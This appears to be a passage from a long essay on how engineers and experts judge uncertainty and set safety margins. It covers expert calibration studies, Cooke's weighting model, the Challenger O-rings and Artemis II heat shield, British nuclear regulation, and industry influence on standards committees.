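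The experts' 50 percent ranges were much worse. If accurate, three or four of the seven should have contained 18.7 feet, but none did. The experts also gave a minimum and a maximum, and only three of those ranges contained 18.7 feet. Many were no wider than the 50 percent range. Hynes and Vanmarcke concluded that engineers use "minimum" and "maximum" so differently that the words are "essentially meaningless" without a probability attached.

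Twenty-six audience members also made predictions, with much less time, and 16 of their ranges contained the answer. They may have given wider ranges because they knew they had done less work, but Christian says the reason is unclear.

All seven experts were predicting the same event at one embankment. Seven well-calibrated experts with independent errors would all miss only 1 time in 128. But people who share a theory and a set of soil tests tend to make similar errors, so the result is weaker evidence than that figure suggests.

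The overconfidence would not necessarily have hurt anyone. An engineer who applied a safety factor of 1.5 to the average prediction would have stopped at 10.4 feet of fill, well short of failure. With the same factor, even an expert who predicted 28 feet would have stopped just short of failure. A profession can therefore judge its own uncertainty poorly and still build safely, provided the safety factor comes from a rule and engineers don't reduce it because they feel sure.

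Advance predictions are uncommon in this field. Van and Barends, in *General Report of Technical Session 3B*, reviewed conference papers that compared calculations with measurements of tunnels, excavations, foundations and landfills. Almost all the engineers had made their calculations after the measurements, and they were satisfied if the two agreed to within 10 to 50 percent. The agreement would presumably have been worse if they hadn't known the measurements beforehand.

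Engineers who calculate their uncertainty from test data can be overconfident too. Christian had a computer draw six values for the speed of a shear wave in soil from a distribution with an average of 240 meters per second. The six averaged 223, with a standard error of 5.7. An engineer with only those six readings would usually have put the true average between about 212 and 234, a range that excludes 240.

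### How to score an expert

Researchers test whether experts know how wrong they could be by asking them many questions and counting the misses. Suppose an engineer gives ten ranges and says that each is 90 percent likely to contain the answer. A well-calibrated expert, whose stated confidence matches how often he or she is right, would miss one on average. Such an expert would miss two or more about a quarter of the time by bad luck, so two misses are only weak evidence of poor calibration. Bad luck is a poor explanation for six misses, because a well-calibrated expert would miss at least that many only about 1 time in 7,000, assuming that the questions are unrelated.

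A good score has to reward narrow ranges as well as correct ones, because an expert can avoid misses by giving ranges too wide to be useful. Someone who predicts that an embankment will take between 0 and 1,000 feet of fill will be right every time. An expert could also match the 90 percent target exactly by giving nine extremely wide ranges and one so narrow that it is almost sure to miss.

A review of such studies, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in the early 1990s, shows that experts' performance varies widely. In one study, ten experts on space systems each gave 90 percent ranges for eight questions about the systems' reliability. About 8 of the 80 correct answers should have fallen outside these ranges, but 35 did. In another study, all eleven experts on how pollution spreads through the air appeared badly calibrated, although their errors were related, which made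 them look somewhat worse than they were. Yet three of four experts on how the same kind of pollution settles on the ground were well calibrated.

Weather forecasters did best. Researchers grouped 17,514 forecasts of rain in Chicago by the probability given. When forecasters said 30 percent, it rained about 30 percent of the time, and the match was nearly perfect across the scale. The reviewers credited repetition, good data, feedback and rewards for accuracy. But when another researcher asked forecasters to give ranges for less familiar quantities, such as the total rainfall over the next five days, the true value fell outside their ranges 30 percent of the time, when it should have done so only 2 percent of the time. The forecasters did about as badly as laypeople answering questions from an almanac.

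Experts can also bias their estimates deliberately, or almost deliberately. Nine physicians who examined 1,531 patients gave probabilities of pneumonia that were much too high. The reviewers suggested that the physicians may have been allowing for missed pneumonia being worse than a false suspicion. Engineers have a similar reason to understate the strength of a beam. A "best estimate" may then already include a margin, and a colleague who adds a safety factor will unknowingly allow for the same danger twice.

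Teams of reliability analysts who worked from the same fault tree and data produced nearly identical estimates, but they could all still have been wrong. This is a reason to be cautious about the consensus of a code committee whose members trained on the same textbooks.

### Giving more weight to experts with better scores

If some experts judge uncertainty much better than others, a decision-maker could listen mainly to them. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method for this in the late 1980s, which he called the classical model. Governments and companies have since used it for questions about nuclear safety, volcanoes and melting ice sheets. It works as follows:

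1. Each expert answers the questions of interest, along with "calibration questions" from the same field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. An answer usually consists of a middle estimate and a 90 percent range.
2. The analyst scores accuracy by asking how likely a well-calibrated expert would be to match the true answers at least as badly.
3. The analyst scores informativeness by how tightly the expert concentrates his or her probabilities.
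4. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get a weight. Experts whose accuracy falls below a cutoff get no weight at all.
5. The analyst averages the experts' probability distributions on the questions of interest, using those weights.

Multiplying the scores makes it hard for an expert to make up for inaccuracy by giving narrow ranges. Suppose one expert scores 0.5 for accuracy and 1 for informativeness. A second gives much narrower ranges and scores 3 for informativeness, but those ranges miss the true value on six of ten questions, so the accuracy score is only 0.00015. The products are 0.5 and 0.00045, so the first expert gets about 99.9 percent of the weight even without a cutoff.

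*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reviewed 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 calibration questions about their own fields. About three-quarters of the experts failed a standard statistical test of accuracy, scoring so poorly that a well-calibrated expert would do as badly less than 1 time in 20.

Combining the experts' full distributions gave more accurate estimates than averaging their median estimates. The simple average had a typical error 1.65 times as large as the error from a combination weighted toward the best scorers, and 1.46 times as large as the error from a combination that weighted every expert equally, using the median of each combination as its estimate. So most of the improvement came from asking experts for ranges and averaging the full distributions, and a smaller part came from favoring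 the best scorers. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The experts' median estimates averaged 533, while both combined distributions had medians close to 200.

### Does the weighting work on new questions?

Weights should perform well on the questions used to calculate them, so critics asked how they perform on others. Clemen left out one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the missing question. The weighted combination beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, and a result at least that good would happen by chance about one time in five. Lin and Cheng extended the test to 40 studies and found that the weighted combinations performed worse on omitted questions than on those used to calculate the weights.

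Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, answered with newer studies and a different test. They set the weights using 80 percent of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. The weighted combination did better in 26 of 33 studies. In an enlarged sample of 49 studies, Cooke and his later coauthors found that it did better in 42.

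Those wins depend on a score that multiplies accuracy by informativeness. On accuracy alone, equal weights did slightly better on the omitted questions, averaging 0.54 against 0.43. The weighted combinations won because their ranges were much narrower. An official planning a budget may accept some loss of accuracy for a narrower range. But an engineer who sets a safety margin by the far end of the range has more to lose if the range is too narrow, and might reasonably prefer equal weights.

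Other statisticians suspected that differences between experts were mostly noise, caused by fatigue or an unlucky choice of questions. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers among the members of each panel, 1,000 times per study. If the experts differed only by luck, the real panel's average accuracy should have landed in the top 5 percent of shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Some experts are better than others at judging uncertainty, though the researchers estimated that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

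Knowing which experts to trust in a particular case is harder. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, seven experts could get either no weight or all of it, depending on which 13 questions were used to set the weights. The tests are therefore evidence that the method works on average, but not that any one panel's answer is reliable.

They also cover only calibration questions, because the analysts seldom learn the answers to the questions they care about. An engineer who is good at estimating how much steel varies in strength may not be good at estimating how often bridges collapse. The forecasters were excellent at predicting tomorrow's rain but poor at predicting five-day totals, so skill does not always carry over from one kind of estimate to another.

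### When to trust an expert's intuition

Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), offered an explanation for this uneven performance. The two psychologists had expected to disagree. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors in judgment, while Klein had studied professionals such as fire commanders, who often made good decisions without comparing options. They concluded that people develop skilled intuition only under two conditions:

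- **A regular environment:** the situation offers cues that are reliably related to what happens next.
- **A chance to learn it:** people get long practice, with feedback that is quick and clear.

Nurses in one neonatal intensive care unit had both real cues to work from and quick feedback on whether they were right. They could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not say how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the cues, some of which were missing from the medical literature.

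A stock picker fails the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. A fire commander can fail the second condition in a skyscraper whose steel has unexpectedly lost its heat shielding, since he has never fought such a fire. Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century physician believed he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid, but his predictions came true because he infected the patients himself by examining their tongues without washing his hands in between.

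Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify, and a feeling of confidence is not one of them. Kahneman and Klein argue that sound and faulty intuitions can feel the same, so it is safer to judge an intuition by the environment and by what the expert has had a chance to learn there.

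In Klein's experience, engineers usually resist requests to judge matters outside their competence. A structural engineer, for example, will refer a client whose project uses an unfamiliar material to someone who knows it. This is compatible with the embankment result, because the seven experts were working inside their own field, and recognizing the limits of a field is a different skill from judging how wide a range to give for an estimate within it.

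An expert's skill also doesn't cover everything within the field, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail, and auditors may judge unpaid bills well but signs of fraud badly. A structural engineer could likewise be excellent at foreseeing cracks but have little skill at estimating the chance of collapse, and feel equally sure of both judgments.

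### Why floors teach more than collapses do

Much of everyday design meets the two conditions. Timber of a given species and size bends by a fairly predictable amount, and occupants soon complain if a floor is too springy. An engineer who specifies piles for a foundation can have one loaded and learn within days whether it sinks too far. She may see hundreds of such results over her career.

She learns far less about collapse. Suppose she designs 100 buildings, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious structural failure over 50 years. The chance that none of them fails is about 90 percent. If another engineer designs 100 buildings that are each five times as likely to fail, the chance of no failures is still about 61 percent, and he will have retired before the 50 years are up. A record with no failures therefore shows little about how safe an engineer's buildings are.

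Christian gives a similar example from soil testing. An engineer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a site contains a layer that will liquefy in an earthquake. Each boring has only a 30 percent chance of detecting the layer if it is there, and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if it is not. Three borings that find nothing should lower the probability of a layer only to about 29 percent, even though such results feel reassuring.

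A profession can detect differences in the rate of rare failures that an individual engineer cannot. Among 100,000 similar buildings, the safer design would produce about 100 failures in 50 years and the more dangerous one about 500, a difference that would be obvious if someone kept count. This is a good reason to trust a code that reflects many engineers' pooled experience over one engineer's sense of what is safe. But the profession can learn this way only if owners report failures, investigators find the causes, and the buildings stay similar enough to compare.

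Rare failures are also hard to predict with formulas. Kahneman and Klein cite a survey of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared experts' judgments with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, the experts did better in 8, and neither had an advantage in the other 65. Formulas did well partly because they apply weak cues consistently. But analysts need many similar cases with measurable outcomes to build a formula, and catastrophes provide few. The success of formulas against clinicians is therefore weak evidence that a calculated chance of collapse will be more accurate than an engineer's guess.

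### How to test a profession

The best evidence about ordinary margins would come from repeating the embankment experiment many times. According to the publisher's synopsis at Blackwell's, predictors at a 1994 symposium at Texas A&M University worked from published soil data and explained their methods and judgments. The organizers compared the predictions with load tests on five footings, 1 to 3 meters across, pushed 150 millimeters into sand. A profession could test how well its members judge uncertainty by doing the same and requiring a range with every prediction.

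Telling a well-calibrated engineer from an overconfident one would take more than five tests. Suppose each engineer gives a 90 percent range for 30 separate structures. A well-calibrated engineer would miss about 3, and would miss 7 or more only about 1 time in 40. An engineer whose ranges miss 40 percent of the time, roughly the rate for the space experts, would miss 7 or more about 98 percent of the time. Thirty tests would therefore distinguish the two quite reliably, provided the structures and soils differed enough that one mistaken assumption did not make every answer wrong.

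Nobody can test estimates of rare catastrophes this way, but researchers could test estimates of rare failures in common equipment. An individual elevator, pressure vessel or electrical transformer seldom fails, but so many are in use that their owners and insurers may know of many failures a year. Researchers could ask engineers to estimate how often each kind of failure happens before showing them the records, score the answers, and check whether the engineers who did well on common defects also did well on the rarest failures. If they did, that would support using Cooke's weights for dangers too rare to count. If they did not, a good record on everyday questions would be a poor reason to trust an engineer's estimate that a dam will fail once in 10,000 years, though it would still be a good reason to trust her beam sizes.

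## How practice drifts toward complacency or excess caution

Engineers learn that a dam's safety margin was too small when the dam bursts, but they learn much less while it holds. A dam whose margin is barely enough for the floods so far looks the same as one whose margin is several times what is needed. A profession's margins can therefore shrink or grow for decades before anyone notices.

Suppose a firm builds its first footbridge twice as strong as the heaviest load will require, and makes each later one 3 percent weaker to save steel. The first 23 bridges stand, though the 23rd has only about 2 percent of strength to spare. With no collapse to warn it, the firm weakens the design again, and the 24th bridge falls. Now suppose a code committee adds 3 percent to the required strength after every scare and never takes any off. After 24 scares, new bridges are twice as strong as before, and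 because excess strength doesn't cause collapses, the committee will never learn from one that the extra steel was unnecessary.

Whether practice drifts toward complacency or excess caution depends largely on who bears the consequences. People who pay for a safety margin every day and haven't seen an accident in years are inclined to trim it, while those who would be blamed for a failure but get no credit for savings are inclined to add to it.

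### Thirty years between bridge failures

In *Structural Accidents and Their Causes* (1977), Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker noticed that major bridge failures had come about 30 years apart. The failures usually listed are the Dee Bridge in England (1847), the Tay Bridge in Scotland (1879), the Quebec Bridge (1907), Tacoma Narrows in Washington State (1940) and a box-girder bridge at Milford Haven in Wales (1970).

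Each bridge was of a different type, but Sibly and Walker saw the same pattern in their failures. The first designers of a type were cautious. Their successors made the bridges longer or lighter, until some effect that had hardly mattered in the early ones became large enough to destroy a bridge. At Tacoma Narrows, that effect was the deck's movement in the wind. The 2,800-foot span had girders only 8 feet deep, and it shook itself apart in a wind of about 42 miles an hour. Sibly and Walker suggested that 30 years is roughly how long it takes for one generation of engineers to replace another and forget why its predecessors were careful.

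If the pattern held, another failure was due around 2000. In June 2000, London's new Millennium footbridge swayed so much under its first crowds that its operators closed it within days. This could count as the expected failure, although nobody was hurt. The worst bridge collapses since then, in Minneapolis in 2007 and Genoa in 2018, fit less well because both bridges had opened in the 1960s. Investigators blamed undersized connecting plates for the Minneapolis collapse, and corrosion was the main suspected cause in Genoa.

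The even spacing also depends partly on which cases were chosen. A railway bridge at Münchenstein in Switzerland collapsed in 1891, near the middle of a supposed quiet period, and killed more than 70 people. A bridge in Seoul collapsed in 1994, about six years before the next failure was due, and killed 32. Five selected failures are weak evidence for a 30-year cycle, but they are better evidence that designers reduce a safety margin while it appears to work, because engineers can trace that process in the drawings of each type of bridge.

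### The O-rings on the Space Shuttle

The best-documented case of complacency concerns the rubber O-rings in the Space Shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters. Two O-rings, each just over a quarter of an inch thick, sealed each joint between booster segments to keep hot gas from escaping. The design did not allow for any erosion of the rings.

The Rogers Commission, which investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, traced the problem with the booster joints back to 1977. A test that year showed that pressure inside a booster opened the joint slightly, though the designers had expected pressure to tighten it. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center objected to the design, but the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, considered it adequate and NASA kept it. Each joint was sealed by two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas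 eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. In December 1982 NASA concluded that it could not rely on the secondary ring if the primary failed, and a few months later it waived its requirement for a backup.

Damage then became common. In January 1985, after a cold spell had left the rings at about 53°F, gas blew past two primary rings. That April, gas burned through a primary ring in a nozzle joint and damaged the ring behind it. Marshall responded with a formal constraint on launching, but the manager of the booster project waived it for each flight that followed. In the Retro Report film *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan says NASA's staff "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

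On the evening of January 27, 1986, the forecast implied that the O-rings would be at about 29°F at launch the next morning. Thiokol's engineers recommended by telephone that NASA not launch with the O-rings below 53°F. Marshall's managers challenged them, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April.

The engineers could not prove their case. The people on the call were comparing only the flights with damage, and because gas had also blown past a ring on a flight at 75°F, the damage seemed to have no clear relation to temperature. When the Rogers Commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage on 3 of the 20 flights with rings at 66°F or above, and on all 4 of those at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300.

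Thiokol's managers talked privately for about half an hour. One told the vice president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company withdrew its objection. *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after liftoff the next day, killing all seven people aboard. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that he and his colleagues had been expected to prove the launch unsafe, although they normally had to prove a launch safe.

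### How a group gets used to a warning

In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996, Vaughan (2015) attributed the launch to what she called the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to treat a repeated departure from its own rules as normal because nothing bad has followed. Many people had instead concluded that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule.

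In Vaughan's account, NASA repeatedly went through the same steps: engineers found a sign of danger, officials acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Each review compared the damage with what the previous review had accepted, so the standard moved a little each time. By 1986 NASA was accepting damage that would have alarmed the same people in 1977. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her calling this "an incremental descent into poor judgment". She found that nobody thought they were playing Russian roulette, because engineering analysis and the safe return of each shuttle had convinced them that flying was safe.

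The timing supports her account, because NASA accepted the joint's behavior years before anyone argued about a January launch. Pressure on the final evening therefore cannot explain most of the drift. But her account fits some people better than others, since the group's standard had moved further than the judgment of some of the engineers who knew the joint best. Boisjoly had warned his superiors in July 1985 that a failed joint could kill a crew, and he and his colleagues tried to stop the launch.

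The same thing happened with the insulating foam on the shuttle's fuel tank. Foam broke off on most flights, and NASA came to treat it as a maintenance problem. In January 2003 a piece struck the wing of *Columbia*, which disintegrated on its way home, again killing seven. Vaughan's later chapter *System Effects* explains that the shuttle had problems with many parts on every mission, so neither eroded rings nor falling foam stood out as a signal of danger.

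### What 24 safe flights could show

The shuttle program lost *Challenger* on its 25th launch. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

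The 24 flights without a loss were weak evidence for choosing between the two estimates. If the true rate had been 1 in 100, the chance of such a record was about 79 percent. If it had been 1 in 100,000, the chance was almost 100 percent. Even at a rate of 12 percent per flight, there was about a 1 in 20 chance of 24 flights without a loss, so the record ruled out only higher rates at 95 percent confidence. This calculation also assumes that every flight carries the same risk, which was untrue of a launch more than 20 degrees colder than any before it.

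The first loss was far more informative, because it was 1,000 times as likely under the engineers' estimate as under the managers'. By the program's end in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or about one loss per 68 missions. If the managers had been right, the chance of two or more losses in 135 missions would have been about one in a million.

NASA had reason to doubt the lower figure before it lost a shuttle. Feynman cited a range safety officer's study of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. He thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature rockets and 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable with the technology of the time. The record of earlier rockets was much longer than the shuttle's own and pointed toward the engineers' estimate.

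Feynman also objected to how NASA's staff used the term "safety factor". Hot gas had eroded a ring to a third of the depth at which a test had shown it would no longer seal, so they claimed a safety factor of three. An engineer who designs a bridge with that factor expects it to stand under three times the heaviest load, and expects no cracks at all under ordinary loads. If an ordinary truck cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge does not have a safety factor of three. The engineer has misunderstood something and cannot know how deep the next crack will go.

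### Flying with a shield that had already cracked

NASA had to judge a similar departure from design before Artemis II, the mission that carried four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026. The capsule's heat shield was supposed to char and wear away gradually on reentry. On Artemis I, an uncrewed flight in 2022, pieces of the charred layer cracked and broke off in more than 100 places. Spaceflight Now's *NASA confident Artemis 2 heat shield will protect crew during re-entry* reports that the Artemis I capsule still landed on target and officials said astronauts aboard would have had no problems.

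That reassurance resembled the argument for the O-rings, but NASA did not rely on it alone. Engineers examined pieces of the damaged shield and reproduced the heating in laboratories. National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* explains that they concluded in December 2024 that the material had cracked because it was not porous enough to let gas escape. More porous parts of the same shield had not lost material in this way. NASA kept the existing shield for Artemis II and changed the reentry path to shorten the time gas had to build up. In January 2026 the agency's new head, Jared Isaacman, spent half a day reviewing the findings with outside experts. *Is Orion’s heat shield really safe?* (Berger, 2026) reports that he then declared "full confidence" in the shield.

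The Artemis II crew came home safely, and in October NASA (2026) confirmed that the heat shield had performed as expected. EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026) reports that NASA counted 9 places where charred material had come off, compared with 103 on Artemis I.

A safe landing alone was weak evidence, because two flights without a loss are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a loss rate as high as 78 percent. The count of damaged places is much better evidence, because NASA's explanation implied that the new path would reduce the damage, and the flight could have shown otherwise. NASA also found the damage consistent with its ground tests. Shuttle engineers had no such success with the O-rings, which kept getting damaged after supposed fixes.

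Still, the result cannot show that flying was the right decision. Even if the crew had faced a 1 in 20 chance of death, they would have returned safely 19 times out of 20. NASA plans to change the shield on later missions, so it has not accepted the cracking permanently.

### The ratchet in British nuclear regulation

Excess caution doesn't produce accidents to investigate, so evidence for it usually comes from estimates of its cost. In 2025 the British government asked the economist John Fingleton to lead a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) concluded that Britain had become the most expensive country to build nuclear projects in, partly because the system "punishes failure but cannot reward success".

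British law requires operators to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". Fingleton argues that people in the industry have concentrated on "as low as" and neglected "reasonably practicable", so that the rule sometimes works as a ratchet. His clearest example is the radiation dose that a nuclear site may give a member of the public in normal operation. The legal limit is 1 millisievert a year, but the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) also sets a much lower objective, below which its inspectors need not press for improvements. It derives the objective as follows:

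1. A risk of death of 1 in a million per year is "broadly acceptable".
2. Each sievert of radiation adds 5 percent to a person's chance of dying of cancer.
3. One in a million divided by 5 percent is 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts a year.

The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts of radiation a year, almost all of it from natural sources and medical procedures. A transatlantic flight adds about 0.08 millisieverts, as much as four years of exposure at the ONR's objective. The calculation also assumes that harm is proportional to dose even at the lowest doses, which scientists cannot confirm.

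When the regulator revised its principles in 2006, it lowered some of its dose targets because average doses in the industry had fallen. It noted that the reductions "were not prompted by reviews of risk estimates". The rule became stricter because operators had done better than it required. The O-ring process ran in the opposite direction, but there too each new standard came from recent results.

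Fingleton also describes Hitachi-GE's attempt to get a reactor design approved in Britain. Some inspectors cited another plant's rule against lifting spent fuel more than 30 centimeters, and one alternative to the proposed layout called for a ramp 230 meters long. The ONR eventually accepted the original design, after much delay and expense. The designers also added air filters that reduced the dose by about one ten-thousandth of the legal limit. If this means the limit for the public, the filters reduced each person's dose by 0.0001 millisieverts a year. Even if a million people received that much extra radiation every year for 60 years, the regulator's own model would predict 0.3 deaths.

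Operators share the blame because they often add a precaution when they expect arguing with the regulator to cost more. One told Fingleton that it had rejected modular construction because the regulator would not have liked it, but the regulator said that nobody had asked it. By contrast, the Atomic Weapons Establishment argued for less stringent earthquake protection on a new building and saved about £94 million and nine months.

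### How strong is the evidence of excess?

The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) largely agrees with Fingleton. It accepts that the industry's interpretation of acceptable risk has "drifted over time", but keeps the legal dose limits and the assumption about small doses.

Others doubt that existing practice is too conservative. Stop Sizewell C, which campaigns against a new nuclear plant in Suffolk, argues in its *Evidence to Nuclear Regulatory Task Force* (2025) that nuclear regulation is already generally proportionate. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex object, in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), that the Review calls existing practice too conservative without giving evidence that readers can easily check. They add that the Review assumes the case for nuclear power and neglects rare accidents with very large consequences.

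The criticism of the case studies is right. Fingleton decided not to cite the supporting evidence for them, partly so that people would speak openly, and he gives no price for the filters. Without one, nobody can tell whether the filters were wasteful, because they would be hard to defend at £50 million but easy to defend at £5,000. The filters might also hold back radioactivity in an accident, and a figure for normal operation doesn't include that benefit.

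The case against the 2006 change does not depend on those missing figures, because the regulator said its view of the risk had not changed. A defender could cite the lower doses as evidence that further reductions were practicable, which is the legal test, but a reduction that was cheap at existing plants may be expensive in a new design. An overly strict target for routine doses also does not show that margins against a major accident are too large, because different equipment protects against each.

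Complacency and excess caution can also occur in the same industry at once. In October 2026 the ONR's chief inspector called the nuclear sector safe and secure. According to nuclear-news' *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (2026), he also reported shortfalls in industrial safety at Sellafield, and the ONR had placed the Hartlepool power station under significantly enhanced attention. Cutting every safety margin by the same percentage would make sites like these less safe.

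### Who notices the drift

Accident inquiries are good at finding complacency, but only after people have died. To catch it earlier, someone other than the person who wants to launch has to compare current practice with the original requirement. The board that investigated *Columbia* recommended that NASA give an independent engineering authority control over technical requirements and all waivers of them. That authority would have had to explain why a ring designed not to erode could go on eroding. It would still have needed good records, including records of flights where nothing went wrong.

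Nothing like an accident inquiry exposes excess caution. Customers may notice it if a competitor offers the same protection for less, but much of the British nuclear industry is close to a monopoly. Fingleton therefore wants the government to define which risks are tolerable and review the definition periodically, and wants operators to compare costs with benefits more often. He also proposes a commission to settle disputes between regulators. Its primary duty would include protecting health and safety, and its secondary duties would be speed and economy. The commission could find waste that safety inspectors have no reason to look for, but it would be poorly suited to detecting complacency if ministers judged it mainly by how quickly it approved reactors.

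Reform has been slow. In May 2026, officials told campaigners that they had no definition of "proportionate" yet (UK government, *NGO Minutes May 2026*, 2026). In September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that only 10 of the Taskforce's 47 recommendations had progressed significantly, and that some of the new risk definitions were more than 90 days late. ONR (2026) has proposed replacing its numerical targets with "risk indicators" and its safety objectives with "Regulatory Focus Levels". The new names may discourage operators from treating the figures as goals, but inspectors would still need a reason for choosing each figure and a rule for when to change it.

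Researchers could measure drift by listing every change to a code's margins over several decades, noting whether the margin rose or fell and what reason the code committee gave. If margins nearly always rose after accidents and almost never fell without a shortage, such as the wartime steel shortage that reportedly led ASME to lower its safety factor, that would be evidence of drift toward excess caution. If margins mostly fell after long periods without failures, and nobody had tested the weaker designs, that would suggest complacency, and engineers would have reason to inspect the newest structures first.

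## Whether professional standards serve the profession's own interests

Many of the people who vote on a code's safety margins work for companies the code affects. An engineer at a boiler company knows a great deal about boilers, but his employer gains if the rules favor the kind it sells. Critics suspect that such committees set safety levels to suit themselves, and in several documented cases the critics have been at least partly right.

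### How a committee adopts a standard

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) writes no standards itself. It accredits organizations that do, ASME among them, and requires them to follow its rules of procedure:

1. The organization announces the project and invites anyone with a direct interest to take part.
2. It sorts committee members into categories, such as producers, users and a "general interest" group that may include academics and officials. On a safety standard, no category should normally hold more than a third of the seats.
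3. Members vote on a draft. Under the usual test, most members must cast a vote, and at least two-thirds of those voting yes or no must approve.
4. The organization also publishes the draft for comment, usually for 30 to 60 days.
5. The committee must try to resolve each objection and answer it in writing. If an objection remains, every member sees it and may change his or her vote.
6. An objector who thinks the committee broke the rules can appeal.

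Producers could hold 10 seats on a committee of 30. If everyone votes, the producers cannot pass a draft alone or block one that the other 20 support. But if six of the others don't vote, a draft needs 16 of the remaining 24 votes, and the 10 producers can stop it. Attendance therefore matters. Most members are volunteers whose employers pay their salaries and travel, and a steelmaker can afford this more easily than a tenants' association.

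The categories are also open to dispute, since a professor who consults for producers may sit in the general-interest group. *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) found that "balance" has no generally accepted definition and that organizations apply it in very different ways.

Defenders of the system argue that a committee without industry members would know too little, because companies run the tests and see the failures. Companies may also have to answer in court for accidents with products built to the standard, so a dangerously weak rule could hurt them. A producer who wants a weak rule also has to persuade users, insurers and officials, who can object in writing.

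### Getting around the rules

These safeguards apply to adopting a standard, but people can also gain an advantage by interpreting one. Hydrolevel, a small company, sold a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. According to Quimbee's case summary, *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corporation*, John W. James was both vice president of a competitor and vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that covered such devices.

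In 1971 James and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay, like Hydrolevel's, satisfied the boiler code. ASME's staff passed the letter to the chairman, who answered it without a vote by the rest of the committee. His reply implied that the device was unsafe, and the competitor's salesmen used it to discourage Hydrolevel's customers. The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) noted that ASME's codes had great economic influence although they were only advisory, and held the society liable under antitrust law.

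In a second case, the National Fire Protection Association held an open vote in 1980 on whether its electrical code should allow plastic tubing around the wires in buildings. Almost all such tubing was steel, and many insurers refused to cover buildings that did not follow the code, according to the Supreme Court's opinion on FindLaw. Quimbee's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* reports that steel producers recruited 230 new members to attend the meeting and vote no. The proposal lost 394 to 390. The association decided that the steel producers had circumvented its rules without breaking them, but in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to shield the producers from antitrust law.

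The steel producers could defend their position on safety grounds, because burning plastic can release toxic fumes. A stricter rule can therefore serve a company's interests, just as a laxer one can, so a committee's caution does not show that its members are impartial.

### Limits that rested on a telephone call

The best evidence of bias toward lax standards concerns limits on chemicals in workplace air. The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a private association despite its name, has published "threshold limit values" since the 1940s. Each is a concentration to which it believes nearly all workers can be exposed day after day without harm. In the early 1970s the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted almost the entire 1968 list as law. The committee that produced the list had no rule requiring a balance of interests.

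Castleman and Ziem (1988), in *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, reviewed ACGIH's published justification for every chemical on its 1986 list. They judged from the text that unpublished letters or reports from companies had been important for 89 chemicals. For another 15, these documents were the only basis for the limit. Together, the two groups made up more than a sixth of the list.

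They then tried to find the documents. With New Jersey's health department, they asked 17 companies for copies and searched old committee files, but found far fewer than half. The justification for zinc stearate, a powder used in rubber, cited many years of exposure without harm, but the company said it had never conducted an organized study. The evidence that ethylenimine had not caused cancer in workers was a Dow Chemical doctor's account of a phone call with a doctor at a German manufacturer.

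The committee also let companies' employees draft limits for their employers' products. Castleman and Ziem (1994) later counted these assignments from committee minutes in *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*. They found that one Dow toxicologist had been assigned more than 40 Dow products and two DuPont employees another 20. ACGIH replied that the whole committee approved every limit. But a meeting could cover 20 to 30 chemicals, and the members were unpaid, so few could have checked one another's work closely.

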